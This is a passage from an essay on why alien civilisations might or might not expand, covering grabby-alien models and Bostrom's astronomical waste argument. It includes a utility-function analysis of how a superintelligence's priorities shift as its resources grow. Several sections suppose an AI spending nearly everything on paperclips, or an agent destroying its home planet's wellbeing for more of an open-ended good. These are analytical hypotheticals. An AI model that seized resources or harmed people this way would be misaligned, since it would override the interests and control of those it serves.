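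Still, the assumption that each civilisation has a small chance p of expanding needs some support. If p were one in a billion, a thousand civilisations would give only a one in a million chance of any expansion. Hart argued that no scientific theory predicts that advanced civilisations will stay at home, since the only species we can study has settled everywhere it could. But one species is very little evidence for a lower limit on p.

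### Reasons that would stop everyone

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983, doubting that civilisations would pursue unlimited expansion. Their reason, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), might apply to all civilisations. They argued that aggressive civilisations don't survive long once they have weapons that could destroy them, so the ones that last are those whose members have all learned to live peacefully with others. These civilisations are also the least likely to pursue "aggressive galactic imperialism".

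This does try to meet Hart's demand, because every civilisation that reached the stars would first have had to survive its own weapons. But a peaceful civilisation could settle empty star systems without attacking anyone. To keep expansion slow, Sagan and Newman also assumed that populations would stop growing. As Drake (1985) describes their model, settlement spreads through the galaxy much as a gas diffuses. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build probes to hunt down self-copying probes.

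In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argued that the usual motives for expansion would disappear. He thought humans spread over the Earth partly because natural selection favoured creatures that filled new territory and left many offspring. An advanced civilisation may consist of machines or minds running on computers, which have no genes to pass on. He expected such a civilisation to be compact and efficient, like a city-state rather than an empire. Spreading out would slow its communications, and it could find more energy near home. Fusion in a star turns less than 1 per cent of its mass into usable energy, while the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much.

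Ćirković gives good reasons not to assume that aliens share our biological urges. However, a machine without genes could still want distant resources as a means to some other goal. His argument is also mainly about what advanced civilisations typically do, whereas Hart needed only one exception. In his conclusion, Ćirković goes further and suggests that the share of civilisations that build galactic empires is very small or vanishing. His evidence includes our not seeing any such empires, but Hart used much the same observation to argue that there are no other civilisations.

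Both replies propose causes that many civilisations would share, and this undermines the arithmetic. For example, there might be a 50 per cent chance that some obstacle stops every civilisation from expanding, such as a law of physics that makes long voyages impossible or a change of outlook that all advanced minds go through. If there is no such obstacle, each civilisation has a 2 per cent chance of expanding. The overall chance for any one civilisation is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one expands is now much lower.

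| Number of civilisations | At least one expands, if they are independent | At least one expands, if a shared obstacle is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Just under 50% |

With a shared obstacle this likely, the chance that at least one civilisation expands can't exceed 50 per cent, however many there are. If we knew that a thousand civilisations had existed, the silence would make us nearly certain that the obstacle was real. But we don't know that, so the silence could also mean that there were hardly any civilisations to begin with.

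The obstacle could also be physical. Ćirković discusses catastrophes, such as gamma-ray bursts, that might strike large parts of the galaxy at around the same time. Shared causes can make expansion more likely too. If settling space helped with almost any goal, as the argument from instrumental convergence claims, civilisations with nothing else in common might all expand.

### Six hours of sunlight

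Hart considered only our own galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked how hard it would be to reach other galaxies. They assumed that humanity had a burning desire to colonise the universe, so their calculation concerns only its capacity to do so.

They proposed a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree. A swarm of mirrors around the Sun, made from the planet Mercury, would supply the energy to launch it. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, automated equipment could take Mercury apart in about 31 years, because each batch of mirrors would power the mining for the next. Launchers fixed in space would then fire the machines straight at their target galaxies, and each machine would carry a rocket to slow itself down at the end.

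| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy, 30 g machine | Time to collect the energy, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

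These times apply if the swarm's whole output goes into the launch. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 design, and even 11,400 years is short compared with the age of the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg don't expect anyone to devote a star's entire output to the launch. They think a civilisation spread over a few stars could do it with spare energy while using nearly all its energy for its own amusement.

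If we could reach other galaxies, civilisations there could have reached us. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. If one in a thousand of those galaxies had held a civilisation, and each civilisation had an independent 1 per cent chance of expanding our way, the chance that none did would be less than one in a hundred billion.

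The calculation's weak points, though, would affect every civilisation that tried to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg say the most vulnerable assumptions are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies, since hitting a speck at these speeds could destroy a probe. If there were ten times as many large dust particles as they assumed, it would be hard to get beyond our small local group of galaxies. A single mistake about dust could therefore remove millions of galaxies from the argument.

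### Expanding to stop someone else

Armstrong and Sandberg object to treating a civilisation as if it had a single will. Some humans would already like to colonise space, including certain religious groups and members of the British Interplanetary Society. As energy became cheaper, a group like this could eventually start colonising on its own. Others might leave to escape a government they hated. Because the universe is expanding, a group that fled fast enough towards its edge could get so far ahead that nobody could ever catch it.

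A government might respond by expanding first, sending what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes" to most of the universe just to stop anyone from escaping. It could also expand to protect itself against a nearby supernova or a civil war, or because it feared what another civilisation would do with the same galaxies.

A civilisation that would prefer nobody to expand could still do so for fear that others will. Suppose it values an untouched universe at 10, a universe it has settled itself at 8, and a universe that someone else has settled at 0. If the chance that someone else will expand is q, waiting has an expected value of 10 × (1 − q), so the civilisation should expand if q is more than 20 per cent. If every other civilisation has an independent 1 per cent chance of expanding, 23 of them are enough to raise q above 20 per cent. If the others reason in the same way, their fear makes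 them more likely to expand, which gives each civilisation a further reason to do so.

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a civilisation in this position has no good reason to hold back from expanding. I think that is too strong, because it assumes that the civilisation cares what happens to distant galaxies or fears that someone will use them against it. It also assumes that expanding takes few resources and keeps rivals out. If these assumptions hold, even agents that don't want to use the space they take have a plausible motive to expand.

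It suggests another explanation of the silence. An early civilisation might have spread its probes through our part of the universe long ago and used them to stop anyone else from expanding. The sky would then look empty even though at least one civilisation had expanded.

### Who ends up with the stars

The civilisations that expand will hold most of the settled space, even if they are rare. If 99 of 100 civilisations stay at their home stars and one settles a million other stars, the expander will hold over 99.9 per cent of the settled star systems. This requires no change in any civilisation's values, and the typical civilisation still has no interest in leaving home.

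Hanson's 1998 paper describes a further kind of selection, which works among the settlers. He assumes that their values differ or can change, that colonies decide for themselves, and that whoever reaches an empty star first gets to keep it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other stars, most of which die on the way. If x is the distance from one colony to the next, T is the time between them, and G is the average number of a colony's seeds that go on to found colonies, the settlers at the very front will be those who

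maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

If two seeds from each colony at the front survive on average, some colonists could launch earlier, before they had the resources for as many seeds, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and take the next stars first. This continues until the colonies at the front move so fast that only one seed from each survives on average. The colonists don't have to enjoy speed for this to happen, because slower ones fall behind.

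In Hanson's model, the few colonists left behind would hurry to catch up. The wave of colonisation could therefore leave large quiet regions full of unused resources, with the occasional untouched star like ours. If so, the lack of aliens on Earth would be weaker evidence against expansion than Hart supposed, though Hanson also thinks we should be able to see the edge of the settled region somewhere.

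This matters for the Eudaimonians, who settle stars to fill them with happy people, and the Locusts, who only want to spread. If Hanson is right, a long enough race would favour whoever behaved like a Locust at the front. But the race might be short. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, probes go directly to distant galaxies, so there might be only two steps between the original civilisation and its furthest colonies, which leaves little time for values to drift. *Space races*, which builds on their model, allows that competition within a civilisation could still lead to different strategies.

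Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. The builders of self-copying probes might also design them to prevent drift. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations. It also says that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. The builders' original motive therefore matters less after launch, because expansion could continue even after they lost interest or died out.

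### Grabby civilisations

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled how expanding civilisations spread through the universe. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. In the model, all grabby civilisations expand at the same speed and stop when they meet.

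The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Evolution may have had to take several very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours. The chance that a planet completes n such steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times longer. From this alone, we might expect most civilisations to arise far in the future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilisations will have taken all the space by then, so any civilisation that finds the universe empty, as ours does, has to arise earlier.

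They estimate the model's three parameters from what we can observe. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, with 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as a plausible range. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear from our own date, assuming that we might soon become one and that our position isn't unusual. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see no changed regions in the sky. If expansion were slow, we would probably see some. If it is close to the speed of light, a civilisation's light reaches us only shortly before the civilisation does, and any place with a clear view of one has probably already been taken.

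They conclude from this that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues say little about why anyone would expand. They point out that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to spread into new territory when they could, and that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to selection of this kind. They accept that only a tiny fraction of civilisations might become grabby, but those few would have a disproportionate effect.

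We should expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy only if a quiet civilisation's chance of becoming grabby is below about 1 in 10,000. The same chance would apply to us. When one of the authors asked people on Twitter about humanity's chance of becoming grabby, the median answer was about 1 in 2.5. Anyone who accepts that estimate should expect that our galaxy has never had another quiet civilisation.

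*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the main recent objection, that machines might spread without leaving signs we would notice from far away, so seeing no frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Ćirković had similarly argued that an efficient civilisation would waste little energy and so be hard to detect. Hanson and colleagues allow for changes too subtle for us to have noticed yet. In that case they can no longer estimate the speed of expansion, but the rest of their model still holds if we would at least notice being inside a settled region. If we wouldn't, we could have appeared after the settlers arrived, and the deadline would no longer explain why we are early.

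*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, by the astronomer David Kipping, uses a simpler model. He uses "infection" for any self-spreading process, whether colonists, machines or germs, that makes galaxies uninhabitable. Infections start at random and spread between galaxies as the universe expands. He told Universe Today that if they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and start in more than 1 in 100,000 galaxies, 99.9 per cent of the universe should be infected by now. If that conflicts with what we observe, fewer than 1 in 10 quadrillion star systems can ever have started one.

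We could only have evolved in a galaxy that was still habitable, so our existence doesn't show that most galaxies are habitable. To rule out a mostly infected universe, we would also need to know that we could see infected galaxies. Kipping's limit applies only to expansion that destroys habitability, so it doesn't cover settlers who leave living worlds alone. He finds it hard to believe either that civilisations are so rare or that they all hold back, and says he has no good answer.

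### What the winners want

If you pick a settled star at random, it almost certainly belongs to the one expander among the 100 civilisations above, but a civilisation picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of having stayed at home. Asking what humanity or some other particular civilisation would do is like picking a civilisation, not a star, so the expander's enormous territory isn't evidence that this civilisation wants to expand.

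Even a civilisation that expands may not value expansion. It might be settling stars for the same reason as the Eudaimonians, or because its founders fled a government they hated. In Hanson's race, a colonist who wanted happy lives and planned to create them later could move just as fast as one who cared only about the race, so selection at the front wouldn't favour either. And a civilisation that expanded only to keep others out could come to hold most of the universe even though it would have preferred to leave it untouched by anyone.

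## When does being able to produce more of a valued thing make it the priority?

Even if the superintelligence likes cheesecake, whether cheesecake becomes its priority depends on what else it could do with its resources. A sensible agent puts each unit of resources where it adds the most value. The value added depends on how much of a good the unit would produce and how much the agent values a little more of that good, given what it already has (what economists call the good's *marginal value*).

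For example, an agent might be able to produce either ten cheesecakes or one library in a day. If another cheesecake would add 0.5 to its utility and another library would add 8, a day of baking adds 5 and a day of building adds 8, so the agent builds. If a new oven doubles the number of cheesecakes it can bake in a day, a day of baking adds 10, and the agent switches to baking. But as it accumulates cheesecakes, each additional one may add less utility. Once another cheesecake adds less than 0.4, a day of baking adds less than 8, and the agent goes back to building.

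With the oven, each day's work yields more cheesecakes, but having more cheesecakes lowers the value of the next one. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily the agent accepts cheesecakes in place of libraries.

### A hundred times better at baking

Economists measure how readily an agent substitutes one good for another with the *elasticity of substitution*, s. If the resources needed to make a cheesecake fall by 1 per cent relative to those needed to make a library, the agent raises its ratio of cheesecakes to libraries by about s per cent. The elasticity is high for goods that can replace each other, such as two brands of butter, and low for goods that people want together, such as left and right shoes.

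A standard utility function that keeps s constant and gives both goods equal weight is

U = (x<sup>(s−1)/s</sup> + y<sup>(s−1)/s</sup>)<sup>s/(s−1)</sup>

where x is the number of cheesecakes and y is the number of libraries. (When s is 1 this formula involves dividing by zero, and U = xy takes its place.) The marginal values of the two goods are in the ratio of x<sup>−1/s</sup> to y<sup>−1/s</sup>, so each falls as the agent gets more of that good.

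Suppose one unit of resources makes A cheesecakes or B libraries. At the best division, the last unit of resources adds the same value in either use, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some across. So

A × x<sup>−1/s</sup> = B × y<sup>−1/s</sup>

which gives x/y = (A/B)<sup>s</sup>. The cheesecakes take x/A units of resources and the libraries take y/B, so the ratio of the resources that go to each is

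(x/A) / (y/B) = (A/B)<sup>s−1</sup>

An agent equally good at both splits its resources evenly. The table shows what happens if it then becomes a hundred times better at baking.

| Elasticity s | Share of resources for cheesecakes | Output of cheesecakes | Output of libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises from 50% to 99% | 198 times as many | Falls by 98% |
| 1 | Stays at 50% | 100 times as many | Unchanged |
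| 0.5 | Falls from 50% to 9% | 18 times as many | 1.8 times as many |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | Falls from 50% to 1% | Twice as many | Twice as many |

When s is 0.5, the agent makes ten cheesecakes for every library but puts ten times as many resources into libraries as into cheesecakes. It can now make cheesecakes faster, and it uses part of that gain to free resources for libraries, which it still makes slowly. Someone who judged its priority by how many of each it made would be badly wrong.

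An agent that cares more about cheesecake starts by giving it a larger share of resources, but this doesn't change whether that share rises or falls as the agent gets better at making cheesecake. If the agent gives cheesecake w times the weight of libraries in its utility function, the ratio of cheesecake resources to library resources becomes w<sup>s</sup> × (A/B)<sup>s−1</sup>. With a weight of 100 and an elasticity of 0.5, cheesecake starts with 91 per cent of the resources and falls to 50 per cent after the hundredfold improvement.

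The same reasoning applies to the Eudaimonians, who settle stars to give people happy lives. If they became a hundred times better at settling stars, they would settle more of them at any elasticity above zero, but they would devote a larger share of their resources to settling stars only if settled stars were a good enough substitute for the other things they value.

### Why so few people farm

Economic history provides many rough tests of this question, because some industries have become more productive much faster than others. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided an economy into a "progressive" part, where output per worker keeps rising, and a part where it can hardly rise. For example, a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences wouldn't welcome a reduction.

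In Baumol's model, if people keep spending the same proportion of their money on each part of the economy (an elasticity of 1), the division of labour between the parts doesn't change. If people instead consume the two kinds of output in a fixed ratio, workers have to keep moving to the part that improves more slowly, until hardly anyone works in the other.

In *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, Ngai and Pissarides (2004) extended Baumol's idea from manufacturing and services to any number of industries and derived a general version of the ratio above. They argue that the elasticity between broad categories of goods is below 1, so labour moves towards the categories where productivity grows most slowly. They say this fits evidence including the long decline of farming as a source of jobs.

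Farming's share of American employment fell from 32.6 per cent in 1910 to 12.2 per cent in 1950 and 1.6 per cent in 2017, according to *Farm Labor, Human Capital, and Agricultural Productivity in the United States* (Wang, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022). Between 1948 and 2017, farm output rose by about 187 per cent while hours of farm labour fell by 83 per cent, so an hour's work produced about 17 times as much. In 2022, only 1.2 per cent of American jobs were on farms, according to *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023).

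Farming, forestry and fishing still provided 26.1 per cent of employment worldwide in 2023, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025). The share was 46 per cent in Africa and 5 per cent in Europe.

Americans still value food highly, and most people would give up almost anything else before they gave up eating. But a well-fed person gains little from another meal, and where the next worker goes depends on the value of the next unit produced.

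Labour is only one resource, and farmers replaced a lot of it with machines, chemicals and hired services. Wang and colleagues found that farms' total use of inputs stayed flat from 1948 to 2017. Since the rest of the economy grew a great deal, farming's share of all resources must have fallen too, though less steeply than its share of labour. The example shows how the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure anyone's elasticity, because an economy isn't a single agent with one utility function.

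The decline needn't be steady, either. In Ngai and Pissarides's model, when the elasticity is below 1, an industry employs a growing share of the labour that makes consumer goods if its productivity is rising more slowly than a weighted average across industries. That average falls over time because the slowest industries get more and more weight in it. An industry in the middle may therefore gain workers for decades and then lose them. Ngai and Pissarides point out that manufacturing followed roughly this course in 16 rich countries. Similarly, a good could become an agent's priority for a while and then stop being one, even if the agent's values don't change.

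### Typewriters and word processors

Getting better at making something can also raise its share of workers. Ngai and Pissarides give the example of typewriters and electronic word processors, which do much the same job. They say the elasticity of substitution between the two could reasonably exceed 1, in which case their model predicts that workers would move to the product whose production improved faster. They offer no employment figures, but few people now make typewriters, which is consistent with the prediction.

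Baumol describes how fine pottery, hand-worked furniture and clothes made to measure became so expensive compared with factory goods that they survived mainly as luxuries. Large, stately houses, which needed many servants, almost disappeared because even the wealthy became reluctant to pay for running them.

The answer depends on how narrowly we define the good. Ngai and Pissarides suggest that labour can move towards the faster-improving products within a category while moving away from the faster-improving categories. For example, more workers might make word processors while fewer work in manufacturing as a whole.

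A civilisation that values happy lives might regard a life on a distant planet as a perfect substitute for one at home. The elasticity of substitution between them would then be infinite, and the civilisation would put all the resources it devoted to happy lives wherever they produced the most. Cheaper space travel could move nearly all of those resources to other stars. But this determines only where the civilisation creates happy lives, while how much it devotes to them depends on how well they substitute for the other things it values, such as art or knowledge.

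### Getting richer

So far the agent has improved at one thing. If its resources double instead, the agent in the formula makes twice as much of everything and the shares stay the same. In reality, the shares often change as people get richer. The main rival explanation for the decline of farming is that people spend a smaller proportion of their income on food as they get richer, which would move workers out of farming even if every industry improved at the same rate. Ngai and Pissarides accept that both explanations could be true.

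Growth in general resources therefore matters most when an agent's wants run out at different speeds. A value is *satiable* if further units add less and less, or in the end nothing, and *open-ended* if each further unit keeps adding about as much as the last. Suppose an agent has one of each, with the utility function

U = 100 ln(1 + x) + 0.01y

and that one unit of resources makes one unit of either good. The first unit of x adds about 69, while the first unit of y adds 0.01, so y looks negligible. But the marginal value of x is 100/(1 + x), which falls as x grows, and the marginal value of y is always 0.01. The two are equal when

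100/(1 + x) = 0.01, so x = 9,999

The agent puts its first 9,999 units into x and every later unit into y.

| Total resources | Share for x | Share for y | Utility from x | Utility from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 691 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 100% | 0% | 921 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 50% | 921 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 921 | 9,900 |

With 20,000 units, y already gets slightly more than half the resources, although x contributes about nine times as much utility. With a million units, y gets 99 per cent of the resources and contributes most of the utility as well, even though the utility function is the same in every row.

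This makes it hard to predict a powerful agent's priorities by watching it while it is weak. An observer could study this agent for years while it had fewer than 9,999 units and never see it spend anything on y. Y would in fact have no influence on its choices during that time, but an observer who assumed the same would be true at a million units would be completely wrong.

A want can take over in this way without being strictly open-ended. If √y replaces 0.01y in the utility function, each further unit of y adds less than the one before, but the marginal value of y falls more slowly than that of x. The agent then gives y about 0.25 units when it has 100 to divide, but 82 per cent of the total when it has a million.

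### One open-ended want among many

If an agent had a hundred satiable wants, one weak open-ended want and enough resources, it would satisfy the hundred and use nearly everything left on the open-ended one. Counting its wants, or even identifying the strongest one today, wouldn't reveal this. An AI could therefore devote nearly all its resources to making paperclips while caring about other things too, which is a reply to the common objection that no real mind would care about only one thing.

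Having many wants may also make an agent likely to have at least one that is open-ended. If each of 100 wants had an independent 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be over 99 per cent. Hart used the same arithmetic for civilisations, and both arguments depend on the chances being independent. An agent's wants may not meet that condition, because one process may have shaped them all, as evolution gave animals appetites that fade once they have eaten.

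"Enough resources" can also be more than exist. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a civilisation could reach up to 4.1 billion galaxies, which would hold about 4.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars at roughly a hundred billion stars each. Suppose each unit of resources in the example is a star. The agent will never spend a star on the open-ended want if that want adds less than about 2.4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> per star. That is an extremely weak want, though. If it added a millionth per star instead of the example's hundredth, the agent would turn to it after the first hundred million stars, a small part of one galaxy.

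If an agent has several open-ended wants, its skills can again determine which one takes priority. Suppose each unit of y is worth 0.01, each unit of z is worth 0.02, and a unit of resources makes either one y or 0.4 of a z. Spending a unit of resources adds 0.01 if it goes to y and 0.008 if it goes to z, so the agent spends all its surplus on y. If the agent improves to 0.6 of a z, spending on z adds 0.012, and the whole surplus goes to z instead. Only in this situation can getting better at producing something make it the priority almost by itself, because neither good becomes less valuable as the agent gets more of it. But the agent must already value both goods in an open-ended way, so its skills alone don't determine which one takes priority.

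A satiable value can still protect something that takes few resources to keep, but a large enough gain in the open-ended value outweighs it. The agent with a million units still keeps its 9,999 units of x, because losing them all would lower its utility by 921 and the freed resources would add only about 100. If x stands for the wellbeing of people on its home planet, they might do well while the agent filled the rest of the galaxy with something they found pointless. But if a project would destroy everything they had and yield more than about 92,000 extra units of y, the agent would go ahead, since each unit of y is worth 0.01.

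An open-ended want may also give an agent a reason to stay at home. An agent might value each untouched star as much as the last. If it valued an untouched star more than anything it could make from one, it would leave alone any star it gained the power to settle. It would have reason to expand only to guard them.

The reasoning in this section also assumes that the agent adds its values together on one scale, but some values don't combine that way. For example, someone might think that further happy lives keep adding value indefinitely, but only while people remain free. The next section considers whether moral value itself grows without limit as the number of good lives grows.

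### Values that an agent never trades off

An agent may rank its values so strictly that no amount of a lower one makes up for any loss of a higher one. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. If both amounts can vary continuously, no ordinary utility function can represent this ranking, so the marginal calculation doesn't apply.

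Suppose an agent ranks the safety of its home planet above cheesecake in this way. It would spend nothing on cheesecake, even if it always wants more, as long as any resources could make the planet even slightly safer. If a hundred units would make the planet completely safe, the agent would spend a hundred on safety and the rest on cheesecake.

But complete safety may be impossible, in which case the agent might use up a million stars to reduce the chance of disaster by a trillionth before it baked a single cheesecake. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips behaves similarly. Strict ranking stops a lower value from becoming the priority, but the agent might still expand as far as it could.

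### A ceiling on utility

A *bounded* utility function limits the total utility a good can provide. Suppose the agent's utility from y is 10 × (1 − e<sup>−y/1,000</sup>) instead of 0.01y. The first unit of y still adds about 0.01, but no amount of y can add more than 10 in total. With a million units of resources, the agent now puts about 995,400 into x and 4,600 into y. The share going to x rises from 1 per cent to over 99 per cent because the marginal value of x falls more slowly than that of y.

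A ceiling on utility affects an agent's behavior only if the agent can get close to it. If the ceiling were 10<sup>30</sup> and each unit of y added about 0.01 until the total came near it, the agent could use every star within reach and still behave as though there were no ceiling. So we learn little from knowing that an agent's utility function has a ceiling unless we also know roughly how many resources it takes to approach it.

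If each of an agent's wants has a limit, more resources eventually add almost nothing, and small dangers are enough to deter the agent from seeking them, as with the agent that wanted only one cheesecake.

### Good enough

An agent might also stop short of the best option on purpose. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that finding the best option requires information that people often don't have. He described *satisficing*, which means looking until you find something good enough and then stopping. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, gives the example of someone in a cafeteria who wants a balanced, reasonably tasty meal. A satisficer takes the first meal that meets this standard, while an optimiser looks at every meal, or as many as time allows, and takes the best.

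Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing, which is a way of pursuing an aim, from moderation, which concerns how much you want in the first place. A person could satisfice and still count nothing less than becoming a millionaire by thirty as good enough. Likewise, a satisficing superintelligence whose standard was a trillion happy lives might still settle a great many stars before it stopped.

An agent with a modest standard can still act on a vast scale. If it accepts the first plan that gives it a 99.9 per cent chance of one cheesecake, that plan might involve settling a galaxy, because a satisficing agent stops searching once a plan meets its standard, even if the plan is wasteful.

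Schmidtz's defence of satisficing also gets weaker as an agent becomes more capable. He thinks satisficing makes sense because searching takes time and effort that people need for their other goals. Hardly anyone, for example, cares enough about the difference between satisfactory and perfect toothpaste to search for the perfect one, or even to work out the best time to stop looking. An agent that could compare a billion plans in a second would have much less reason to stop at the first acceptable one.

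Schmidtz also doesn't think that "good enough" justifies choosing an option you know to be worse. Suppose you are selling a house and receive offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time. Both are satisfactory and you prefer the larger one. You can't defend taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because the other offer is too. The philosopher Michael Slote, by contrast, holds that a rational person may knowingly choose the lesser option. Who is right may not matter for predicting an agent, since someone could build an AI that satisfices whether or not that is rational. But an AI that follows Schmidtz's rule will take the better option whenever it can see both.

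Moderate wants are a more dependable reason to stop. Schmidtz allows that someone might prefer moderation for its own sake, or cultivate modest desires about money to leave more time for her children. Such an agent stops because it has what it wants, so it wouldn't continue just because it could search faster. Its standards might still rise. Schmidtz observes that what people consider good enough tends to go up with their expectations, and he says he doesn't know whether people can aim higher without also becoming harder to satisfy.

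An open-ended value can also leave an agent with no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that waiting another day to drink it is always better. But waiting forever means never drinking it. Schmidtz thinks the sensible thing is to pick a day, such as New Year's Eve, even though the next day would have been better.

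A civilisation that wanted as many happy lives as possible could face the same difficulty. As long as it could create more lives by first using its resources to gather more resources, it would do better each day to expand and create the lives later. Expansion would take all its resources during that time, although it valued expansion only as a means. The matter within reach is finite, so waiting would eventually stop increasing the number of lives it could create, but that might be billions of years after the first probe left.

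## Must a consequentialist put cosmic expansion first?

Consequentialists judge an action by how good its results are, and utilitarians are consequentialists who measure this by the welfare of people and other sentient beings. Nearly all the matter and energy we could ever use lies beyond Earth. Bostrom makes the best-known argument from the size of the universe, and he concludes that utilitarians should put most of their effort into avoiding disaster, even though these resources can seem to oblige any consequentialist with the right technology to put expansion first.

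### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by noting that stars are shining on empty space. An advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people, so the longer this is delayed, the fewer good lives are lived. To estimate the loss, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.

Bostrom assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes at most 10<sup>17</sup>. One star could then power 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people at a time, and the supercluster could power 10<sup>38</sup>. If each lives for about a century, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century means losing 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives a second,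 which he rounds up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

For anyone who doubts that simulated people are possible, he also gives figures for biological humans, assuming that an average star could support 10<sup>10</sup> of them.

| | Simulated people | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by one star | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Supported by the supercluster | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
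| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10<sup>29</sup> | Over 10<sup>13</sup> |

Even the lower estimate is over ten trillion lives a second. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He could have chosen a larger region, but another civilisation is more likely to have taken part of a larger region before we arrive.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, although these figures seem to imply that they should speed it up as much as they can. An *existential risk* is a risk of something that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could achieve. Such a catastrophe might mean we never settle the stars, while anything else we do now would probably change the date of settlement by decades at most, which is little compared with the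 billions of years that galaxies last. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

A simple model gives the same answer. Suppose that the stars will be usable for T years, that a settled supercluster produces the same value every year, and that we have a probability p of surviving to settle it. Raising p by 0.01 at the price of a delay of d years leaves the expected value unchanged when

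(p + 0.01) × (T − d) = p × T, so d = 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01)

Suppose that, if we survive, expansion would produce value at a constant rate for a billion years, and that our chance of surviving is 80%. A delay of up to about 12 million years would then be worth accepting to raise that chance by one percentage point. For any starting chance, the limit is at least 10 million years, because the raised chance can't exceed 100%. At 80%, a century's delay would be worth accepting for a reduction in risk of only about 1 in 12 million.

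The number of people the supercluster could support doesn't appear in this equation. If it were only a thousand, the choice between safety and speed would be the same, because the value of each would shrink by the same proportion. The huge population matters when a utilitarian compares safety or speed with something unrelated, such as curing a disease today.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. LessWrong's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* gives his name for this rule, *maxipok*, short for maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome. Someone who accepted his argument might spend a career preventing pandemics and never work on space travel. The possibility of settling space would explain why that work was so important, but expansion wouldn't be the priority until civilisation was reasonably safe.

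Even then, utilitarians would value expansion only as a means. If they could create as many equally good lives without leaving home, they would have no reason to leave. The Locusts, who care only about enlarging their territory, would go anyway.

### What the numbers leave out

Bostrom's figures describe what a civilisation could do. To show that expansion has enormous value, he also needs these premises:

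- Expansion on this scale is possible.
- It is better for more people with good lives to exist.
- Value keeps adding up, so that one more good life adds as much however many there already are.
- Lives in the distant future count as much as lives now.
- The future would contain enough good to outweigh the bad.

Bostrom states most of these assumptions. He considers it a modest assumption that the lives would be worth living, because most people think present lives are, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. He also points out that non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty could accept the argument, if that value adds up across people and doesn't count for less when it comes later.

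Some consequentialists value things that expansion would destroy. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, compares several views. On a view that values welfare, a colony on a dead planet is probably an improvement. On one that values flourishing ecosystems, even a single settler might be an improvement, because a human body contains a large community of microbes. But on a view that values undisturbed, lifeless places, settlement makes things worse. Consequentialists with the same ability to settle space could therefore reach opposite decisions about whether to do it.

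### The people who would never exist

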